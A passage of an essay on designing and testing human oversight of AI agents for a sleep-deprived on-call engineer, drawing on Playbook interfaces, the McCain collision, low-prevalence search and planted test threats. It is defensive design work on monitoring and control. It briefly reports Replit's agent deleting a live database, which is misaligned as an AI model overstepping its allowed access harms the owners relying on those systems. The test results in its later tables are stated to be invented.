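Practice made at least as much difference as sleep. Accuracy rose from 0.73 in the first session to 0.79 in the second, so trained pilots might lose less accuracy without sleep, or lose it only in harder manoeuvres. Only about half the participants did any trials at levels 1 and 2, so a small loss there could have gone unnoticed. The analysis also left out 56 of the worst failures, trials in which people had flown more than 200 metres from the station. The rested sessions took place in the early afternoon and the sleepless ones at 07:00, although the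 researchers expected this to matter little.

Piechowski and colleagues suggest that the novelty of the task motivated people to compensate for their sleepiness at the easier levels, which would fit Hockey's compensatory control model. The researchers didn't compare manual docking with giving brief commands to an automatic pilot, so the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a tired person may still manage simple movements but lose accuracy when a manoeuvre combines many of them. This is a reason to let a machine combine the movements, provided the person can still tell it what to achieve.

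### Calling a play

American football coaches prepare plays in advance so that during a game they can call one by name and every player knows what to do. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people work with automation, built an interface called Playbook on this idea.

1. During the day, the team writes a play called "Make room on a disk". Its goal is 20 per cent free space. It may pause jobs that can wait, compress logs, and move files once a checked copy exists. It may not touch customer orders.
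2. At night, the engineer calls the play by name. If she wants more control, she can add a detail, such as "don't pause the reports".
3. The planning software works out which jobs to pause and which files to move, and checks that the plan can succeed in time.
4. The phone shows the plan's main steps and expected result. If she accepts it, the agent carries it out and comes back to her if it can't stay within the play's limits.

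Letting the person decide how much to specify is the important feature. In 2005, Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues published three experiments in which people directed teams of up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Depending on the experiment, participants could give the robots plays, steer them from point to point, or do both. Plays helped people win more often and more quickly when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. People also did better when they could mix plays with manual control, though the extra choice slightly increased their workload. In the third experiment, flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight.

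The result with eight robots suggests a risk for night work, because choosing how much to specify is another task and a busy person may have no attention left for it. An engineer who has just been woken should be able to call a play without giving any details and get a safe version of it. The game is weak evidence about slow software incidents, since its players were watching the whole field and could see a bad play fail.

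### Loose and tight reins

In 2003, Frank Flemisch and colleagues at NASA proposed the relationship between rider and horse as a model for automated vehicles. A rider can let the reins hang loose and leave the horse to find its way along a path, or shorten them and guide it closely past an obstacle. Even on a loose rein, the horse won't normally run into a tree. Rider and horse feel each other's intentions through the reins, so they can share control by degrees instead of passing all of it back and forth. Later prototypes for cars and aircraft used sticks that push back against the driver's or pilot's hand.

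For a software agent, the equivalent of the rein is how much it may do before it reports back. During the shop's software update, an agent on a loose rein could update ten servers before reporting. On a tighter rein, it would update one server, test it and report. On the tightest, it would show each command and wait. The engineer needs only two buttons, "closer" and "freer", and a vague feeling that something is wrong is reason enough to press "closer".

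The metaphor suggests design ideas but isn't evidence that they work. It also leaves out a delay that riders don't face. Over the engineer's connection, each question and its answer spend a total of 12 seconds in transit. If the agent asked about each of the 100 servers that still have the old software, the delays would add up to 20 minutes, not counting reading time. She would also be back to answering a long run of nearly identical prompts. A tight rein should therefore loosen after a few successful steps, but only after the screen has shown her the proposed change and she has agreed to it.

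A phone doesn't let a person feel what the agent is doing, the way a rider feels a horse through the reins. The joystick experiment by Gilbert and colleagues was inconclusive, so designers shouldn't assume that adding vibration to a phone would provide this feedback. The agent has to send a short report after each stage instead.

### Learned control of a robot arm

Some wheelchair users control a robot arm with a joystick. The arm may have seven joints, but the joystick moves along only two axes, so users normally have to switch repeatedly between controlling, say, the hand's position and its angle. Dylan Losey and colleagues (2020) replaced this switching with a mapping from joystick movements to arm movements, which the robot learns from examples.

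1. Somebody guides the arm through useful tasks, such as scooping and pouring, while the computer records the arm's position and movement at each moment.
2. A neural network learns to compress each movement into one or two numbers, and to reconstruct the movement from those numbers and the arm's current position.
3. The user's joystick then supplies the numbers. If *z* is the joystick input and *s* the arm's position, the network turns them into a full movement *a* = *f*(*z*, *s*).

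The same push on the joystick might make the robot arm scoop when it is near a bowl and tilt its hand to pour when it is near a plate. Losey and colleagues wanted a mapping from joystick to arm that lets the user reach every position the task requires, gives the same push similar effects in similar positions, and makes a harder push produce a larger movement.

In feeding and cooking tasks on a real robot arm, people worked more efficiently with learned control than with existing methods, and found the tasks easier. But the learned mapping from joystick to arm can reproduce only the kinds of movement it was trained on. If nobody demonstrated lifting the spoon over a tall glass, the user may have no way to make the arm do it, even when they can clearly see the need.

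The method suits tasks in which a person can watch the effect and correct it immediately. If an arm starts to pour too early, the user can see it and pull the stick back. Deleting a folder happens all at once, so the user can't correct it partway. For the shop's agent, a learned mapping from taps to actions would be a poor choice unless every action the mapping could produce were easy to undo.

### Choosing among the agent's plans

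Sleep-deprived people find it hard to think of alternatives, so an agent can propose several and let the overseer pick one. A safe version of this process has five steps.

1. The agent drafts many possible plans.
2. The gate removes any that break its rules.
3. Software selects two or three plans whose consequences differ. Three ways of compressing the same logs would be one plan for this purpose.
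4. The screen shows each plan's result, duration and undo time, drawn from independent records where possible.
5. The overseer picks one or presses "None of these", which leaves everything reversible and brings in another person.

Claude Code's users engaged more with plans than with permission prompts, though they were presumably alert and at their desks. Showing several plans may help more, because the engineer can compare them and see what each one leaves out. Several plans can also mislead the engineer if they share a mistake. For example, every plan may begin by deleting a folder that the agent wrongly believes contains old backups. People may also tap the first plan more often simply because it comes first. A team could check for this by changing the order between rehearsals, while keeping it fixed during real incidents.

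### Who fills in what the person leaves out

All these methods work by letting the user leave out details, so the designer has to know where those details will come from and what happens when they are wrong.

| Method | What the person supplies | What fills in the rest | Where a wrong guess shows | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named play | A name, and details if she wishes | The play's limits and the agent's planning | In the plan, before it starts | Add a detail or call another play |
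| Rein | How far the agent may go before it reports | The agent's own decisions up to that point | In the next report | Undo the last stage and tighten the rein |
| Learned mapping | One or two numbers | Patterns in past demonstrations | In the movement itself | Move the stick the other way |
| Choice among plans | One selection | The agent's draft | In the stated consequences | "None of these" |

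Even a very capable agent can guess wrong, because instructions leave out things that only the person knows. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded at up to 74 per cent more tasks than agents that had to work without interaction. That is the best case, and answering questions takes attention, so at night an agent should ask only when the answer would noticeably change the result. Otherwise it should choose the option that is easiest to undo and report what it assumed.

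Somebody has to set the limits on guessing beforehand, in a form the agent can't reinterpret. Of the 21 agent products Wang and colleagues examined, 16 let users set boundaries and 14 let them write rules, but the quality varies greatly. If a rule permits reading files in one project folder, ordinary software can check every attempt exactly. If the rule is a sentence in plain English, the agent usually interprets it, which Wang and colleagues consider no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. Writing the rules automatically isn't reliable either, since a system called AgentSpec missed nearly 30 per cent of the necessary ones.

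In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a working database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to permissions so broad that the agent could write to live systems during development work. Removing that access would have been a much stronger safeguard than wording the user's request better. The shop's team should likewise write and test the limits of each play during the day, so that the engineer's brief answer at night can't accidentally widen them.

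### Hidden modes on a warship's bridge

When a few inputs have to serve many purposes, designers are tempted to use *modes*, which are system states that change what an input does. Modes become dangerous when the person can't see which one is active or is wrong about it. A learned mapping is especially prone to this problem because the effect of a push changes with the arm's position, and no label marks where it changes.

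At 05:24 on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the official summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the destroyer turned into the tanker's path after its crew came to believe they had lost steering.

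The official findings, reproduced in the boating publication PassageMaker, show that the steering had not failed. The helm station controlled the ship's direction, and the crew were moving control of engine thrust to the lee helm station next to it. In doing so, one of them unintentionally moved the steering to the lee helm too. The helmsman's controls no longer had any effect, so he thought the steering had broken down.

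The engine controls added a second hidden state. The ship's two propellers had separate touchscreen throttles, which the crew could link to move together. The throttles weren't linked when the order came to slow down, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, so the ship turned left faster. Nobody else on the bridge was checking how he carried out his orders, and nobody noticed the mismatch. While the crew tried to regain control from another steering position at the stern, someone there also briefly turned the rudders left by mistake.

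Pressing one button could probably have prevented the collision. The investigators found that the emergency override would have restored steering, but the crew didn't press it when they thought they had lost control. They had misunderstood what was happening, and a simple control is useful only if people recognise the situation it is for.

The steering system was in "backup manual" mode, which let one station take over steering without the other's agreement. Soule writes in a blog analysis of the official report that this was the ship's usual setting. He adds that it remains unclear who transferred steering, since both sailors involved said they had been trying to move thrust, not steering. The investigators thought the transfer probably came from the lee helm station.

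Tiredness made recovery harder. Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea* reports that the bridge team had averaged nearly five hours of sleep in the previous 24, and that the collision happened in the early morning, when the body clock is at its low point. The investigators concluded that acute fatigue, particularly the lee helmsman's, had reduced the watch's awareness and ability to respond. Fatigue can't explain everything, because the written procedures didn't describe how to transfer control between stations and the training didn't ensure that sailors could do it. The official probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of training and procedures. The investigators also found that the touchscreen design had made the errors more likely, but not that it alone had caused the collision.

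The Navy decided to go back to physical controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy planned to begin fitting destroyers with mechanical throttles and a traditional helm within 18 to 24 months, after crews overwhelmingly said they preferred them. Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* gives summer 2020 as the date for the first new throttle.

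Sailors' preferences aren't the only reason for the change. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes investigators explaining that an operator can feel a mechanical control move and see its position. According to Task & Purpose, physical throttles also make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed. Two levers at different angles would have made that error much easier to see. But levers alone don't show which station is steering, so they address only part of what went wrong. The surveys covered preferences and didn't measure whether crews made fewer mistakes.

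Something similar could happen at the shop. Suppose the phone has one "Pause" button, which applies to whichever job the engineer looked at last. She opens the web-server update, goes back to the disk warning and presses "Pause", expecting the reports to stop. The update pauses instead, and the disk keeps filling. The button should name its target ("Pause the nightly reports"), and the target should not change when she looks at another screen.

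When the second engineer takes over, both phones should show who is responsible for the disk and who is responsible for the update. Neither job should move to him until he accepts it, and accepting one shouldn't silently transfer the other. The *McCain* investigators also criticised the decision to rearrange critical controls while other ships were close. At the shop, a handover may be necessary when time is short, but changes to the agent's settings or control layout can wait.

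### Three buttons for 03:00

The shop can combine plays with a choice among plans. Its three buttons always appear in the same order and keep the same general meaning in every incident. Below each name, the phone shows what the button would do now. At 03:05, the disk is 93 per cent full and the screen could read:

> **The main database disk will be full at 03:40 if nobody acts**
>
> **Get more time**
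> Pause the nightly reports. The disk will then fill at about 04:50.
>
> **Repair**
> Pause the reports. Copy last midnight's backup to another server and check the copy, then delete the original. This will be finished at about 03:55.
>
> **Hand over**
> Call the second engineer. Pause the reports until he takes over.

*Buy time* allows only actions that someone can undo within five minutes, and it never deletes anything. It is the best first choice for a person who has just woken, because it needs little judgement and makes the next decision less urgent.

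*Repair* lets the agent deal with the problem within the limits of a play. Here, copying and checking take an assumed 50 minutes, and the disk would fill before then if the reports kept running. The play includes pausing the reports, so the engineer doesn't need to notice this. The gate allows the final deletion only when its own records show a complete second copy. The agent must make a separate request for anything outside the play.

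*Hand over* gives the decision to a second engineer. Until that engineer accepts it, the agent may only take actions that allow more time for the decision. The stop control stays in its own place on the screen, away from these buttons, so that engineers don't easily confuse stopping the agent with asking it to do something else.

When the engineer presses a button, the phone sends her choice and the number of the plan on her screen. The gate checks that this is still the current plan. If the plan has changed during the six seconds, the gate runs nothing new and shows her the revised plan. Without this check, she could approve one plan and set off another, which would be a hidden mode caused by the slow link. Once the agent has acted, the gate compares the predicted result with the server's own monitoring data.

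Her answer carries at most 1.58 bits, but it may start dozens of actions. The details of those actions come from the daytime work on the plays, the company's records and the agent's planning. The control is therefore as safe as those sources, and a team can test it on likely situations before anyone has to use it.

| Situation | What she presses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The nightly reports are filling the disk | Buy time | The agent pauses them, and the deadline moves from 03:40 to 04:50 |
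| The ten web servers fail their tests after the update | Repair | The agent restores the old software on those ten while the other 190 carry the traffic |
| A runaway log is filling the disk, but the agent blames the reports | Buy time, twice | The first attempt fails visibly, and the second stops the extra logging |
| The database has been saving some delivery addresses wrongly since midnight | No button solves it | The system must admit this and help her reach other people |

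If the runaway log is filling the disk, the agent's guess is wrong but harmless. The engineer pauses the reports at 03:05. If they were the main cause, the disk would be about 93.3 per cent full at 03:10, but the server's monitoring shows 94. The gate reopens the decision with the message "Pausing the reports did not help. The disk will still be full at 03:40." The agent looks for another cause and finds the log, and "Buy time" now offers to stop the extra logging. The mistake has used up five of the 35 minutes, and the engineer didn't have to discover it herself.

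The wrong addresses are harder to handle because each button works only if someone has prepared a response. Closing the shop would prevent more bad records but lose 400 orders an hour. Restoring the midnight backup would remove the faulty records, along with every good order placed since. It might be better to keep taking orders and ask the warehouse to hold all parcels until someone has checked the addresses. But the agent has no connection to the warehouse, and nobody has written a play that involves it.

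Pressing "Hand over" would get the second engineer to a laptop, where he might find it easier to investigate, but he still wouldn't have a prepared answer. A fourth button for wrong addresses would solve only this problem. The screen should say "No prepared plan fits this problem", state what the records show, and give the warehouse's night telephone number. The engineer can explain the situation faster by phone than by typing, and the person who answers can hold the parcels while she finds out how many addresses are wrong.

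## Testing the interface with tired people

The shop's screens draw on experiments with life-support simulators, sonar images and browser warnings, but nobody has yet tested them on an engineer whose phone has just woken her. A test has to recreate her conditions, show people some dangerous requests and count each kind of response. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents, argues that evaluations of oversight should measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and how well the system recovers, not just check for an approval button.

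### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | The share of dangerous requests that people refuse or make harmless |
| Safe requests refused | The share of harmless requests that people refuse |
| Time to a correct decision | From the first ring to the press that starts a workable course |
| Time to a completed stop | From the agent's first faulty action to the end of its last one, according to the servers' own logs |
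| Neglected side tasks | The share of side tasks that nobody has finished or handed over by their deadline |

Someone who refuses everything catches every danger, so the top two measures belong together. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, called *d′*, from a general readiness to refuse. If *H* is the share of dangerous requests caught and *F* the share of safe ones refused, then

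*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it. Suppose people catch 60 per cent of dangerous requests with an old prompt and refuse 10 per cent of safe ones. With a new prompt, they catch 80 per cent and refuse 25 per cent. *d′* is 1.53 for the old prompt and 1.52 for the new one, so the new prompt has made people more suspicious but no better at judging. That may still be a good trade for three requests a night, but not for 60.

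If ten out of 40 people never reach a correct decision and the team averages only the other 30 people's decision times, a design that makes slow people give up will look fast. The team should keep all 40 in the results, count the ten as slower than the time limit, and report the median and the slowest tenth. It should also count unanswered dangerous requests separately, because the expiry rule, rather than the person, protected the database in those cases.

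Reviewers sometimes miss a danger because the screen didn't show it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. For each miss, the team should therefore record whether the screen showed the information needed to recognize the danger.

### Recreating a bad night

| Condition | How to create it | Cost | What is still missing |
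|---|---|---|---|
| Slow link | Software delays every message by six seconds and cuts the connection for thirty | Very low | Little |
| Darkness, gloves, one free hand | A dark room, the gloves people wear at work, a bag in the other hand | Very low | The movement of a vehicle |
| A long run of routine prompts | Replay an evening's real requests before the dangerous one | Low | Habituation over weeks |
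| Short sleep | At most five hours' sleep, then an evening session | Moderate | The early-morning low |
| A night awake | Supervision until a session before dawn | High | Several bad nights in a row |
| Abrupt waking | Ring the phone while the person is asleep | High | Fear for a real business |

The test should replay the requests that each design would have sent. Under the shop's old rules, that means 43 prompts before the dangerous one, and under the new rules two or three. If both groups saw 43, the test would compare the wording of the prompts but not measure the benefit of sending fewer.

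It is hard to verify that participants have stayed awake. Smith and colleagues dropped five of the 41 people who started their sonar study because they couldn't confirm that those five had stayed awake throughout. A team that relies on participants' word will include some who napped, and their results will make the interface look more robust than it is.

Testing people after a short night's sleep is a cheaper substitute. In *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues tested 60 people in a driving simulator. Half slept normally and drove in the morning or afternoon. The other half slept at most five hours and drove between 8 p.m. and midnight. In each half, some drove by hand and others had an automated car. Trained raters watched the drivers' faces, and when a sleep-deprived driver looked moderately sleepy, the researchers triggered a difficult traffic situation. In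 the automated car, half of the sleep-deprived drivers looked moderately sleepy within 25 minutes.

Waiting for signs of sleepiness before starting a test is useful, because a test at a fixed time may catch some people while they are still alert. Drivers who were short of sleep took 3.2 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 for rested drivers, a difference that Vogelpohl and colleagues call marginal. Lack of sleep may not explain the whole difference, because the drivers who were short of sleep also drove later in the day, and the rested drivers had been driving for about an hour when their difficult situation began. Testing a rested group in the evening would have separated the effects of sleep and time of day.

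Abrupt waking has no easy substitute, since a person who is already awake can't imitate sleep inertia. The simplest method is to phone volunteers at home at an unannounced time on an agreed night, and have them wear a wristband that shows whether they were asleep. The phone should connect to a copy of the shop's systems, so that a groggy volunteer can't damage the real ones.

Ethics limit what a team can ask of participants. Smith and colleagues had approval from a review board and let participants withdraw without penalty. They paid $525 for completing the whole study, but paying for each session is safer because a single payment at the end gives an exhausted person a reason to carry on. Engineers tested by their own company may not feel free to refuse, so someone other than their manager should recruit them, and their scores should stay out of appraisals. Nobody should drive home or go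 straight back on call after a night awake. People with epilepsy or another condition that sleep loss can worsen shouldn't take part, and no team should recreate the engineer's third bad night in a row to make the test more realistic.

### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

A test in which half the requests are dangerous will make almost any interface look better than it is. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also decide more quickly that nothing is there when targets are rare.

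*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. In the formula above, *H* and *F* both fall while *d′* stays about the same. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and the analysis was able to include fewer than half of the eligible results.

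These were visual searches, and reading a command is a different task. Still, half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment on prompts were harmful, compared with one in 300 at the shop, so its volunteers' catch rates are probably higher than they would be on a real night. The comparison between its four prompts is more reliable, since all four were tested with the same share of harmful requests.

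### Planting dangerous requests

A planted test signal is a fake request that looks dangerous but is harmless, used to check whether the overseer notices it. Similarly, airport X-ray machines have for years inserted stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and recorded whether the security officer reported them.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well planted images measure people's performance. It covers about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The machines added a threat image to 2.9 per cent of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and officers who had found more of the planted images also found more of the real items. But the planted images were easier to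 spot, so an officer who finds 90 per cent of them will probably find fewer than 90 per cent of real threats.

Planting also changes the behaviour it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a T or an O among similar letters. Each letter appeared in 10 per cent of the ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and told people afterwards where it had been. In one experiment, four-fifths of the extra targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter in ordinary displays rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra displays.

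Eye tracking suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. If the shop planted only database deletions, its engineers might get better at spotting those while still approving a request to send customers' addresses to a stranger. The size of the benefit in practice is also uncertain, because a quarter of the displays in these two experiments were plants, far more than any workplace could tolerate. Planting is also not clearly better than other remedies. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

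Becker and colleagues recommend telling people straight away when they have missed a planted danger, but Caruso and colleagues found a stronger bias towards "nothing there" in studies that gave feedback after every answer. This may be because people who get feedback after every answer mostly hear that there was no danger, while people who get it only on planted dangers are reminded that dangers occur. An interface should therefore reveal each planted danger after the person answers and give no feedback on routine approvals.

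People can also learn to recognise the plants themselves. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport security officers rated 600 planted images, and judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those projected into bags. A planted request at the shop could give itself away by loading without the usual six-second delay, or by naming a server that doesn't exist. Several precautions help:

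- Base the plants on past accidents and near misses, and cover every type of danger that the gate can send to a person.
- Send them through the same link and screens as real requests, with records to match.
- Replace them regularly. The airport changed at least 10 per cent of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy ones faster when people catch nearly 90 per cent.
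- Compare the catch rate for new plants with the rate for old ones. If people do much better on the old ones, they have learned the plants.
- Now and then, have a real agent attempt something dangerous in a copy of the system. This corresponds to the airport's tests with real items, and it checks the gate and the records as well as the person.

A planted test must not hide a real problem. When an airport officer finds a planted gun, the officer has to examine the same bag again without it. The shop's phone should likewise show again any real request that a planted one displaced. The system should give each planted request a mark that the engineer can't see but the service that carries out commands can, so that nothing runs if the engineer approves it.

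### How many people a test needs

If people catch a share *p* of *n* dangerous requests, a simple 95 per cent interval for the true share is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Anthropic's testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so *p* is 0.136 and the interval runs from about 11.5 to 15.7 per cent. That is precise enough to rule out bad luck as the explanation, but the interval accounts only for chance.

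Comparing two groups takes more people than many teams expect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with a two-sided 5 per cent test, each group needs about

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people who each see one dangerous request, where *p̄* is the average of the two shares. For the fall from 17 to 5 per cent that Anthropic reports over a session, *n* is about 105. A test with 20 people in each group would usually miss a decline of that size, and its designers might wrongly conclude that their prompt doesn't wear out.

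Showing each person *m* dangerous requests reduces the number of people needed, but by less than a factor of *m*, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If the correlation between those answers is *ρ*, the total number of answers has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If *m* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each group needs about 105 × 2.8 / 10, or 30 people. But dangerous requests would no longer be rare if each person saw ten in one evening, so the team has to spread them over several sessions.

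The simple interval fails when nobody misses anything, because its width is then zero. Suppose 30 people each see one dangerous request and all 30 catch it. If the true miss rate were 10 per cent, this would still happen 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent of the time, so the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a miss. Waking 300 people to show that nobody can delete the last backup would be wasteful, because the gate is supposed to block that deletion whatever the engineer presses, and software can try 3,000 variations of the command in an afternoon.

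### The same people by day and by night

People differ greatly in how carefully they read, so a comparison is more sensitive when each person is tested against their own daytime performance. To compare the old and new alerts, every volunteer would do four sessions, using each alert once by day and once at night. The sessions should be at least a week apart, and nobody should see the same dangerous request twice. The order of sessions should vary between volunteers, because practice could otherwise hide the effect of tiredness, as it may have in the sonar study.

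The team wants to know whether the new alert reduces the harm that a bad night does. Statisticians call this an interaction. It is the fall from day to night with the old alert minus the fall with the new one, and the answer can depend on the scale. Take these invented results:

| | Caught by day | Caught at night | Fall | Odds by day ÷ odds at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old alert | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 2.25 |
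| New alert | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 2.25 |

Measured in percentage points, tiredness lowers the catch rate half as much with the new alert. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no results, uses odds instead, which are the catches divided by the misses. Measured in odds, tiredness has the same effect with both alerts, so there is no interaction. Both calculations are correct, but a missed request does the same harm whichever alert the person had, so the team should decide by percentage points and report both. The model should also include a term for each person, because four results from one volunteer aren't independent.

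Detecting an interaction takes about four times as much data as detecting an average difference of the same size between the two alerts. A small team may not be able to collect that much. It can still test whether the new alert is good enough at night, which matters more for the shop.

### Pass criteria for 03:00

The team should write down its criteria before the test so that it isn't tempted to fit them to the results. The shop has only two engineers, so suppose it joins other companies to recruit 40 people who do similar on-call work. Each person goes to sleep at midnight after a full working day. At 03:00 the phone rings in a dark room because the disk is filling, and the person responds over a link with the same delays as the shop's. During the incident, each person gets four safe requests and one request to delete the live orders database. While they are looking at the phone, an agent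 also starts to spread a faulty setting. The criteria and results below are invented.

| Measure | To pass | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | At least 90%, with the lower end of the 95% interval at 80% or more | 36 of 40 (90%; interval 77–96%) | Fail |
| Safe requests refused | At most 15% | 17 of 160 (11%) | Pass |
| Workable choice within 5 minutes of the first ring | At least 90% | 37 of 40 (93%) | Pass |
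| Agent fully stopped within 30 seconds, or 60 if the link drops | At least 95% | 38 of 40 (95%) | Pass |
| Ten web servers back in service or handed over by the end | At least 90% | 29 of 40 (73%) | Fail |

The interval in the top row uses Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula for small groups. One more catch would have been enough to pass, so the failure mainly means that 40 people are too few to establish an acceptable catch rate when four of them miss.

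The web servers are a much clearer failure. Eleven people fixed the disk and left ten servers out of service, although a line at the bottom of the screen mentioned them. Making the line larger might help a little, but it would be better to meet the shop's existing requirement that nobody should have to remember the servers. The team then has to repeat the test with new people, because the first 40 know what to expect.

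Suppose the same 40 people also did a daytime session with a different dangerous request, and 39 caught it. Four caught only the daytime request and one caught only the night-time one. The catch rate is then 7.5 percentage points lower at night, with a 95 per cent interval from 3 points higher to 18 points lower. The test therefore can't show whether waking people made them worse at catching the request, and it would be wrong to advertise the interface as "unaffected by tiredness".

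### What to record after release

Even a good test covers only a few nights, while habituation builds up over months. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend putting known bad items into the approval stream and recording how many of them people catch. They also recommend logging how long requests wait, how many approvals each person gives per hour, how long people look at each request and how often they overrule the agent. If someone approves a 70-word prompt two seconds after it opens, that is good evidence that they didn't read it.

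The shop should add the time of day, the time since the phone woke the engineer, the state of the link and the time each stop took. Without those, it couldn't tell whether a poor result came from the prompt or from the conditions that night. When each plant appears in the shift also matters. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study of planted images in which officers under a high workload began to find fewer threats after ten minutes.

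Planted requests are less useful for judging individual engineers. Buser and colleagues found that an officer's score needed about 100 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone. At three requests a night and the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, the shop would plant one request about every 12 nights, or 32 a year, and would need more than three years to reach 100. If the two engineers together caught 29 of the year's 32, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 76 to 97 per cent, which is precise enough to notice a collapse but not to rank one engineer above the other.

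The shop also shouldn't wake anybody for a plant, or send one while a real deadline is running. Live plants will mostly reach people who are awake and have time to think, so they can reveal habituation but not the effects of sudden waking. To test those effects, the company has to repeat the 03:00 rehearsal with volunteers, at least whenever it changes the agent, the alert or the phones.
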